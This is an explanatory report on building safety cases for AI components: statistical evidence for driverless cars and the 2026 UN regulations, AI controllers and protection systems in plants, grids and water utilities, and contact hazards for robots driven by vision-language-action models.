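Nobody knows λ, so engineers use the value that gives the lowest chance of survival, which is why the method is called conservative. This rate is low enough for the fault to have caused no failures during the test but high enough to cause them afterwards. The table gives the resulting minimum chance of survival.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Survives as long again | Survives ten times as long |
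|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 0% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

For example, engineers who are 95 per cent confident in a design and test it for 10,000 hours can expect it to survive the next 100,000 with a probability of at least 96.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a tenfold gain from the same amount of testing. But examining the design contributes more than testing it does. With no testing at all, the engineers could already expect a chance of survival of at least 95 per cent, and the 10,000 hours reduce the greatest possible chance of failure only from 5 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

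Developers do not have this prior confidence in an AI component. For a perception network, "no faults" would mean never missing a person anywhere in its operational design domain. Developers do not expect that of any network, so *p* is close to zero and the last row of the table applies.

Engineers could start from a weaker belief, for instance that the network's failure rate is probably below one in a million. This is mathematically valid, but they would need grounds for the belief. With conventional software, the grounds come from reading and checking the design. With a network, they would come largely from its test results, and it would be a mistake to count those results again as new evidence.

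The warehouse company can still have the prior confidence in a guard that it lacks in the network. If it thoroughly checks a simple speed limiter, it can reasonably claim to be 95 per cent sure that the limiter has no faults, then strengthen that claim with a few thousand hours of testing. The claim covers only the hazards that the limiter prevents.

A single failure also undermines the argument for a shorter test. It proves that the system has a fault, so *p*, the probability that the system has no faults, falls to zero and a short test is no longer sufficient. Under the simple bound, by comparison, one failure lengthens the test by a little over half.

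### Learning from the first years of service

A new aircraft type starts with a small fleet, so its maker does not need evidence for a billion hours at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to build up the evidence in stages, a method called *bootstrapping*. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, given the prior confidence in the design. The first year's flying then serves as evidence for a larger fleet in the second year. Five tenfold steps lead from 10,000 hours to a billion. The total chance of a failure from a design fault stays below 5 per cent throughout, because the engineers estimate a 5 per cent chance that such a fault exists.

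Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping when a company relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Calculation supports his position. Without prior confidence, a company that expands its operations tenfold after each failure-free period has a 10 in 11 chance of at least one failure at the next step. It would discover its failures when they happened on public roads. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when a company has justified prior confidence, so the disagreement is mostly about which companies have it.

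Some disagreement remains over fairness, because early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and falls with experience, which is how British safety law treats many industrial risks. That defence is sound for a well-understood aircraft but much weaker for a driverless car whose starting risk nobody can estimate well, especially since the pedestrians around it did not choose to take part.

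Companies also repair the faults they find. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which repairs make a fleet considerably safer over time, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. Repairs work well in aviation because aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, and operators report minor incidents promptly, so a fault has a good chance of being found before it kills anyone. How much repairs help a car company depends on whether its failures repeat.

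### When most failures are new

Koopman has long argued that driverless cars face a *heavy tail* of rare events, meaning that each kind of event hardly ever happens, but there are so many kinds that together they happen often. For example, two imaginary fleets might each meet one dangerous situation every 10,000 miles. The first meets ten kinds, each once every 100,000 miles, while the second meets 100,000 kinds, each once every billion miles.

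After a million miles, each fleet has encountered about 100 dangerous situations. Suppose its engineers then fix every kind it has encountered. The first fleet has encountered each kind about ten times and has probably missed none, so its expected rate of dangerous situations falls to one in 220 million miles. The second fleet has encountered about 100 of 100,000 kinds, so its rate falls by 0.1%.

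Both companies did the same amount of driving and the same number of repairs, but their records look different. Almost everything the second fleet met, it met only once. This is a useful warning sign, and it has an exact form. If kind *i* occurs at rate *r*ᵢ, the kinds still unseen after *T* miles have an expected combined rate of

Σ *r*ᵢe^(−*r*ᵢ*T*)

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is this sum multiplied by *T*. A company can therefore estimate the rate at which it will meet new kinds of danger by dividing the number of kinds it has seen once by the distance driven. If a company's last million miles included 40 kinds of dangerous situation that occurred only once, it should expect to meet new kinds at a rate of about 40 per million miles. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this method during their wartime codebreaking.

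The estimate depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. They will count more single sightings if they treat a kneeling worker and a worker lying down as separate kinds. The estimate also does not measure how serious the next surprise will be. Still, it gives a safety case a number for surprises that no list of scenarios can contain, and a company can track that number from month to month.

### Evidence after an update

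A testing record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each vehicle drove 100 miles a day, they would cover RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year. But the vehicles belong to several companies, which use different software and keep changing it.

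Even if all 8,000 vehicles ran the same software, monthly updates would limit each version to 24 million miles of driving. A month without a death would still be consistent with a rate as high as one death per 8 million miles, more than ten times the US average in RAND's calculation.

Throwing away all earlier evidence after each update would be too cautious. Suppose the old and new versions behave identically except in certain situations, which the car meets at a rate of δ per mile. Any additional failures must come from those situations, so

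λ(new) ≤ λ(old) + δ

If engineers correct one speed limit in a map, δ is tiny and they can say exactly where the difference will appear, but retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere. Suppose the company replays old recordings through both versions and they decide differently once every 10,000 miles. Nearly all of these differences may be harmless, but the additional risk stays below the human death rate only if fewer than one in 9,200 of them is fatal. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the company would have to examine about 27,600 differences without finding a fatal one.

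The company needs about 276 million miles of recordings to find 27,600 differences, which matches RAND's requirement. But it can replay the same recordings for every new version instead of driving the distance again. However, a recording cannot show how a cyclist would have reacted if the car had braked a second later, so the company also needs a simulation it can trust.

Moving unchanged software into a different vehicle raises a similar difficulty, since the brakes and sensor positions may differ. British officials have suggested approving driving software as a separate unit, which could avoid repeating assessments for each type of vehicle. They would still require manufacturers to validate it in the vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations. The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that regulators audit how companies manage their AI, including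 data, testing and changes to models, so that they need not reapprove the model after each update. Regulators could learn from such an audit whether a company tests its updates carefully, but not how often a particular update fails.

### The UN regulations of 2026

The two regulations that prompted these proposals are the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted them on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, including those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it does not take effect there automatically. According to NHTSA's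 *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory starts its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and can give written notice that it cannot adopt it.

Manufacturers must submit a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, meaning the company's organisation and procedures for finding and controlling risks. This system must be audited, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report on their performance, and every vehicle must carry a device that records safety data.

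A Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is sensible, because no regulator could run a test long enough to measure the death rate, and a short list of fixed tests would mostly show that a company had prepared for them. The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge whether an argument is good enough.

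The rules give that person little to measure against. The draft released for comment required a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US industry's lobby group, objected that the draft neither defined this driver nor explained how to demonstrate equivalence. It also complained that the draft required "sufficient" validation from manufacturers without specifying how much was enough. The group has an interest in lighter duties, and in the same comments it calls the rules on simulators too detailed. But Consumer Reports (2026), which wants stricter oversight, also told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

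Later guidance leaves the choice to manufacturers. Under one proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they explain how they have applied the idea of a competent and careful driver. They may combine several approaches and need not treat any of them as the best. For example, a manufacturer could model an attentive driver's reaction time or compare its fleet with accident records. These two methods can lead to very different standards, because accident records include drunk and distracted drivers.

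The guidance proposals on unknown scenarios are modest. In April 2026, the European Commission suggested that assessors judge how well a company's tests cover the range of possible situations by four things: the operating environment, the manoeuvres the system can perform, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that none of these is enough alone. All four measure coverage of situations somebody has already thought of. A company could also report how often it still encounters new kinds of danger, which would give an assessor more information about the heavy tail.

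Another proposal, from the engineering body SAE, would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of collisions during their own road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the causes. GlobalAutoRegs lists both proposals. Root-cause analysis suits a conventional program, but Japan warned in October that it is difficult for *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing the car's actions. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider special requirements for them. Until such requirements exist, a company with an end-to-end system may have to offer more training and another round of tests, as the drone team did.

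Regulation No. 185 also has gaps. In September, British officials found that some of its requirements had no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. The drafting group has begun a second phase of work. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as "definitive validation of this technology".

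The European Union's 2022 rules, available on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that a driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The rules give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of what this might mean. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 900 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. The death rate is therefore best understood as a target for the whole safety case, with testing as one part of the evidence.

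Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, framed so that driverless vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers are safer than average, so a company cannot meet this standard just by beating national accident statistics. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform technical approval, while Britain separately authorises vehicles, licenses operators and monitors vehicles in use.

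In the United States, the manufacturer may remain the only judge of its own safety case. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asks for independent experts to verify them. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### Safety performance indicators

If deaths are too rare to count, companies can count something more frequent. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, which Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case but does not prescribe particular tests. It also has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds. Crossing a threshold is evidence that a particular claim in the safety case is false. An example is the check on whether a car keeps a metre away from pedestrians.

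An indicator differs from an ordinary statistic in that it is linked to a claim. Suppose a safety case claims that perception misses a pedestrian in at most one of every 1,000 encounters, and relies on a backup guard to handle those cases. In 20,000 encounters, the company should see at most about 20 misses. If it sees 35, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because if it were true, chance would produce that many misses in fewer than one of every 600 sets of 20,000 encounters. The company has learned this without waiting for an injury, and knows which part of its argument to revise.

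*Lagging* indicators count outcomes, such as crashes and injuries, while *leading* indicators count precursors, such as near misses. The European Commission tested some leading indicators on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead was the best at separating crashes from normal driving, with a score of 0.883. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

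These are good results for such simple measurements, but separating crashes from normal driving is easier than predicting a crash. The recordings also came from human drivers, and those who follow too closely tend to be the ones who crash, so following distance is a reasonable warning. A driverless car could keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit something it fails to detect.

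The same problem limits any estimate of deaths based on near misses. If human drivers have 100,000 near misses for each death, a company might divide its own near misses by 100,000 to predict its death rate. That works only if its cars' near misses lead to deaths about as often as human drivers' do. They may do so less often if the cars brake faster than people. But a car can also cause injuries of a kind that human statistics barely include, as Cruise's did when it moved off with someone underneath. Indicators are much more useful for disproving a safety case than for confirming it.

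### What fleet records show about deaths

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes in its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with crash data for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent). By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo put the reduction at about 90 per cent.

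This is strong evidence that the cars had fewer serious crashes than the average human driver on those streets. The interval is wide because there were few such crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement. Waymo has an interest in the result, although it has to report many of the underlying crashes to NHTSA. A more important limitation is that the comparison group represents average drivers, including drunk ones, rather than the careful and competent driver in the UN and British rules.

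The evidence about deaths is far weaker. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes over that distance, both started by other drivers. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another vehicle.

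With two deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from less than a fifth of the US average to more than five times that average. Waymo did not cause either crash, but leaving them out would be reasonable only if the comparison also left out human crashes that somebody else caused, and the national rate includes those. The national rate also includes rural highways, where Waymo was not carrying passengers. The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but fatal crashes may not follow the same pattern, and two deaths are too few to show whether they do.

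Other fleets are harder to assess. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and in 2026 it sought to streamline and renew the requirement, according to an agency notice. Consumer Reports points out that crash counts cannot be used to judge safety unless companies also report how far their vehicles drove. It also wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved. These details would help investigators identify which claim in a safety case had failed.

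Recalls can reveal hazards that injury statistics miss. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 because they might drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. No child was hurt in the school bus incidents, so they don't appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Austin's school district discovered about 20 of them from the cameras on its buses. Recall figures count the vehicles that had the software, not how often it failed, so they can't be used as failure rates.

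## AI control in power plants, grids and water systems

A safety case for AI has a better starting point in a chemical plant or power station than in a robotaxi, because the plant's designers already assume that the control system will sometimes fail and build a separate protection system to shut the plant down when it does. If a company uses a neural network to control normal operation, it can keep that protection system and, at first sight, most of the existing safety case.

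### Separate systems for control and protection

Suppose a heated vessel normally operates at a pressure of 8 bar and could burst at 20. The control system adjusts the heating to keep the pressure near 8. If the pressure reaches 12, a *safety-instrumented system* cuts off the heat. It has its own sensor, a small computer that compares the reading with the limit, and a valve that shuts off the fuel. If this system also fails, a mechanical relief valve opens at 15 bar. A *demand* is any occasion when the safety-instrumented system has to act.

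The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires a company either to build its control system to the standard or to keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions.

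Nuclear plants usually have a limitation system between the control system and the shutdown system, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe. The control system runs the reactor efficiently, the limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and the shutdown system stops it when it violates a safety limit. For example, if one of several coolant pumps fails, the limitation system can cut the reactor's power to a level that the remaining pumps can handle. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and carry their own risks. A reactor core still produces about 6 per cent of its full heat just after shutdown, so it must still be cooled. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed but then lost their cooling.

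An AI controller would most naturally replace the first of these systems. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that nobody has a method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. They suggest that conventional systems could keep the component's outputs within a safe range, so that the plant relies on its architecture rather than on the component. They also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI.

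### An AI controller's effect on the hazard rate

With one layer of protection, engineers calculate

hazard rate = demand rate × probability that protection fails on demand

If the AI controller drives the vessel to its pressure limit once a year, and the protection system fails on one demand in 1,000, the hazard occurs about once in 1,000 years. If the controller does this 50 times a year, the hazard occurs about once in 20 years, even with the same protection system.

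Engineers therefore don't have to list the network's failure modes, but these still matter because they determine the demand rate. Nobody can reliably predict that rate for a new network, but a plant can measure it far more quickly than a robotaxi company can measure its death rate. A controller that causes 50 demands a year will cause about four in its first month. If the true rate were one a year, the chance of four or more in a month would be about one in 500,000.

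The company could agree in advance to return to conventional control after two demands in a month. A controller that causes one demand a year would trigger this rule by chance in about one month out of 300, while one that causes 50 a year would usually trigger it within weeks. By then, the plant would have relied on its protection system twice, with about a 1 in 500 chance that the system failed at least once. The rule works only if the old controller is still installed and staff still know how to run the plant with it. The count restarts when the company retrains the network or changes the raw material, since either could change how often the controller reaches a limit.

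*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also covers thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

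### Demand modes

IEC 61511 treats a system that has to act 50 times a year differently from one that acts once. A safety function is in *low-demand mode* if it has to act no more than once a year, and in *high-demand mode* if it has to act more often. In *continuous mode*, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. The targets come in four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Intertek (2026) sets out as they appear in IEC 61508:

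| Level | Low demand: failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

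Under IEC 61511, engineers may use either measure in high-demand mode. The hourly measure does not depend on the demand rate, so a company that used it could conclude that 50 demands a year are hardly worse than ten. For some faults that is correct. Suppose the fuel valve seizes once in 500 years on average, and staff test it once a year. If only the test reveals the fault, a seized valve goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action 0.1 per cent of the time and fails on one demand in 1,000. With 50 demands a year, however, a seized valve will fail on a real demand within about a week, which reveals the fault. The hazard therefore cannot occur more often than the valve seizes, once in 500 years. The simple formula gives once in 20 years because it counts all 25 demands that a seized valve would miss in six months.

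The simple formula is right if the valve works but cannot cope with one situation in 1,000, perhaps because the pressure rises faster than the valve can close. Each demand then carries an independent risk. The table compares the average time between hazards in the two cases.

| Demands per year | Valve occasionally seizes | Valve cannot cope with one situation in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 years | 1,000 years |
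| 10 | 560 years | 100 years |
| 50 | 510 years | 20 years |

A valve that is too slow for the situation is a systematic failure, and the IEC acknowledges that engineers cannot quantify such failures statistically. An AI controller makes these failures more important because it may create situations that the designers of the protection system never considered. A company should therefore not use the hourly measure to dismiss a high demand rate.

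An AI controller that raises the demands on a safety function from one a year to two could mean the plant has to install a second valve, because the function moves from low-demand to high-demand mode. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that a SIL 2 function may rely on a single channel in low-demand mode but must keep working after one hardware fault in high-demand mode.

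Lundteigen and colleagues also give the example of a drum that collects waste gas before it goes to a flare. A valve must open when the pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as backup, and the plant tolerates one accident in 10,000 years. With two such demands a year, the valve system may fail on one demand in 200. With 20, it may fail on only one in 2,000, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. With the same hardware, staff would have to test the system 36 times a year instead of about four. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment. A plant whose AI controller causes too many demands would therefore do better to reduce them than to test more often.

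### How much credit a control system may claim

IEC 61511 limits how much a company can rely on any ordinary control system. Under the 2003 edition, the company may not assume that dangerous failures of the control system occur less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the control system also acts as a protection layer, for instance by reducing the heat after a cooling pump fails, the company may claim only that it reduces the risk by a factor of less than ten. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the 2016 revision kept the limit on the failure rate. Kenexis says the current rules also include the ceiling of ten and limit how many times a company can claim this reduction in a single scenario.

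An AI safety case can use these limits because they do not depend on how the control system works. But the lowest rate a company may assume is once in 11 years, and a particular network's rate may be far higher. An analyst who used this figure for a controller that causes 50 demands a year would underestimate the hazard rate by a factor of about 570. The safety case therefore also needs the measured demand rate.

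Putting AI inside the protection system is much harder to justify. IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, and voting on its first part closed in November 2026. The summary in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the changes, but the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis. BSI, the British standards body, says on its page about a draft of the same document that the draft excludes only one of the three classes of AI technology that ISO and IEC distinguish, the one for which no known measures are enough. For AI that needs additional measures, engineers must also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440, one part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026.

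### Demands nobody designed for

Designers size a protection system for the demands they expect. IEC 61511 requires them to identify conditions that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once. With separate conventional controllers, that might happen only after a power cut. An AI system that optimises a whole site could push several units towards their limits at once because the price of their product has risen. The flare could then be overloaded even if each unit's protection worked.

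AI can also increase the demand rate without controlling anything. The nuclear regulators describe a system that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbines and recommends skipping some maintenance. Poor advice would make the turbines trip more often, which would shut the reactor down more often and place "undue demand" on its safety systems. The AI is not wired to the reactor, so engineers can find this route to the reactor only if their hazard analysis includes the maintenance planners who read the AI's recommendations.

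The hazard-rate formula is also wrong if one cause, such as a shared sensor or an attacker, both creates the demand and disables the protection. In 2017 attackers got into the safety-instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down, apparently because of an error in the attackers' code. Somebody who controls both the safety system and the plant's control system can disable the protection and then create the demand. An AI tool with access to both networks would make that easier. CISA therefore recommends sending data from the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network.

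### Operators, alarms and the 2003 blackout

A plant's safety case often counts its human operators as a protection layer. Suppose a plant has ten upsets a year and its operators correct nine, leaving one demand on the protection system. If an AI system decides which alarms the operators see, they may not correct an upset that the AI misses. In the worst case, the protection system would face ten demands a year, even though neither that system nor the controller had changed.

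On 14 August 2003, conventional software failed in a similar way at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Its alarm program stalled at 2:14 p.m. without warning. The server that ran it failed 27 minutes later. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed after another 13 minutes. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators saw no alarms and discounted telephone calls from people who had noticed trouble. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

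The manufacturer, General Electric, later traced the stall to two processes that had changed the same data at the same moment. It said the software had run for more than 3 million hours without triggering the fault. Even that record supports only a claim of less than about one failure per million hours. The second server protected FirstEnergy against broken hardware but not against a flaw in the program. The nuclear regulators warn of the same danger on a larger scale if several reactor sites install the same AI system.

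FirstEnergy's operators had good reason to trust their alarms, which had nearly always worked. The nuclear regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise conventional logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions, which they cannot do with a neural network. Operators may second-guess all the AI's decisions, or trust it so completely that their checks become a formality. CISA adds that people who rely on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agency recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

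False alarms make such checks harder to sustain. Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 pumps every day and wrongly reports a fault in 1 per cent of the healthy ones, while one pump a month develops a real fault. Staff will receive about 300 false alarms for each real one. CISA therefore asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with how common real faults are.

Both sets of guidance recommend human oversight, but how well it works depends on the time and information available. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before an operator notices. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish systems whose output people can check before the plant acts on it from systems that act too quickly for such checks. With the faster systems, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain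 its failures. CISA is firmer about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

### Systems that cannot simply stop

The industrial model works best when stopping a plant makes it safe. A water utility cannot stop for long, because a town needs water for drinking and firefighting, and low pressure can let contaminated groundwater into leaking pipes. Engineers can still build in simple limits. For example, if a treatment works takes its chlorine from a small tank that holds one day's supply, a faulty controller cannot add more than one day's supply. The tank does not help if the controller adds too little, so the utility also needs a sensor to detect poorly treated water and a store of clean water to use while staff fix the problem. WaterISAC, the water industry's security centre, passed the new AI guidance to utilities in *CISA and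 Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) and warned that attackers are increasingly targeting industrial control systems.

On an electricity grid, an action that protects one machine can endanger the rest of the grid. On 28 April 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose and generators disconnected. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more disconnections. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds.

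Protective devices can also act at the same time because they follow the same rule. On 10 July 2024, a damaged power line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in under 90 seconds. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts almost at once. According to NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, the data centres' power systems counted the dips and disconnected after three in a minute. This protected the computers but raised the grid's voltage, which operators then had to lower.

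Neither event required AI, but AI could make such shared reactions more common and harder to foresee. Suppose 600,000 homes have batteries that each draw 5 kilowatts when charging, and each battery charges half the time. If the batteries charge independently of one another, their total consumption will typically stay within a few megawatts of 1,500. If they all run the same model and respond to the same price, consumption could jump from zero to 3,000 megawatts, which is as large as the sudden imbalance that continental Europe's grid keeps reserves to cover. Safeguards against overheating in each battery would not detect this problem, even if they worked perfectly.

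Engineers can deal with this at grid level without understanding the model. They can limit how quickly a group of batteries changes its consumption, or make devices respond at different times. Since 2022 Britain has required new home chargers for electric cars to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start or stop charging at scheduled times. The delay spreads out the change in demand whatever software made the decision. It would not have helped in Virginia, where the data centres had to react to a voltage dip immediately.

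### Where companies use AI

According to CISA, operators use predictive machine-learning models close to the equipment, for example to detect faults, and language models for business tasks. Recent projects mostly fit this description. Staff at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power station, use a generative AI system to search the plant's documents. PJM, the largest US grid operator, announced in 2025 that it would work with Google on AI tools for processing applications to connect new power plants. California's grid operator planned a trial of generative AI for analysing reports of equipment outages. These choices suggest that grid operators preferred to start with office work, where an employee has time to find a mistake. A mistake could still matter if it led the operator to take the wrong line out of service.

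A few industrial plants use controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In early 2022 one ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. Its developer, the automation company Yokogawa, announced in 2025 that several such controllers were running gas treatment at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili plant. The companies reported that the controllers had cut the use of steam and of amine, a chemical that removes acidic gases, by 10 to 15 per cent. For a safety case, it would be more useful to know how often the plant's protection system had to act before and after the controllers were introduced.

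## Robots run by general-purpose models

The controllers at Fadhili only run gas treatment, so engineers can work out what might go wrong. A robot that takes spoken instructions in a home or workshop has no single job. Its owner may ask it to fold towels in the morning and clear the kitchen in the evening, and the engineers preparing its safety case cannot know in advance what the owner will ask for.

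### From an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements of a robot's motors. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which can already answer questions about images, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Each recording pairs images and an instruction with the movements that followed. The VLA learns to produce similar movements a fraction of a second at a time, using new camera images at each step.

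*Gemini Robotics* (2025) described a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Google DeepMind that controlled robots directly and followed open-ended instructions. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that its successor can control an entire humanoid. Under the model's control, a humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf. Developers can adapt a smaller version of the model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

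In Google DeepMind's system, a VLM called Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs the VLA. It splits a request into steps, passes them to the VLA one at a time and uses video to judge when each is finished. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that, 57.4 per cent of the time, the VLM correctly judged which fifth of a task the robot had reached, better than competing models. Other robots have no VLA, and their VLM chooses from a few programmed movements, such as picking up whatever is at a given point in the image.

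### A hazard list without a job

An STPA starts with losses and hazards, and engineers derived the warehouse robot's four hazards from its job of carrying shelves among people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the smaller VLA as a general base for many tasks on two-armed robots and warns that it has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training. Engineers can still list the losses for such a robot, because injuries and fires are unacceptable whatever its task. They can also list hazards that come from its body, such as an arm moving too fast near a person.

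The remaining hazards depend on what the robot handles and where it puts it. If the team writes "the robot leaves an object in a dangerous place", inverting the entry gives a rule that nobody can check, because "dangerous" is as vague as "unsafe". Listing the robot's commands doesn't identify these hazards either, because the same command, "open the gripper", can be safe when the gripper holds a towel over a basket and dangerous when it holds a hot pan over a curtain.

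### Hazards of contact

Engineers can limit *contact hazards*, which come from force, speed and distance, without knowing anything about the model. Suppose an arm with an effective mass *m*₁ hits a part of the body with effective mass *m*₂ and stiffness *k*. If the body part acts like a spring, the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(μ*k*), where μ = *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)

ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 guidance for robots that work beside people, treats the chest as a mass of 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and allows a brief force of 280 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may therefore move at up to 0.63 metres per second where it could hit someone's chest. A conventional speed limiter can enforce this maximum speed whether the command comes from a vision-language-action model or a hand-written program.

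The model can still change the conditions that the speed limit depends on. If the robot picks up a 10-kilogram load, the limit falls to 0.48 metres per second, so the guard has to measure the load. If the robot picks up a knife, a limit meant for blunt contact no longer protects people, and the arm's force sensors cannot detect that the object is sharp.

A humanoid is harder to stop safely because cutting its power makes it fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. Its guard therefore needs a controlled stop that keeps the robot balanced or lowers it to the ground.

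Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. This is useful as an extra layer of protection, but a safety case should not rely on it to prevent collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in an earlier model as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A laser scanner wired to the brakes would better support the claim that the robot will not hit people.

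### Hazards of meaning

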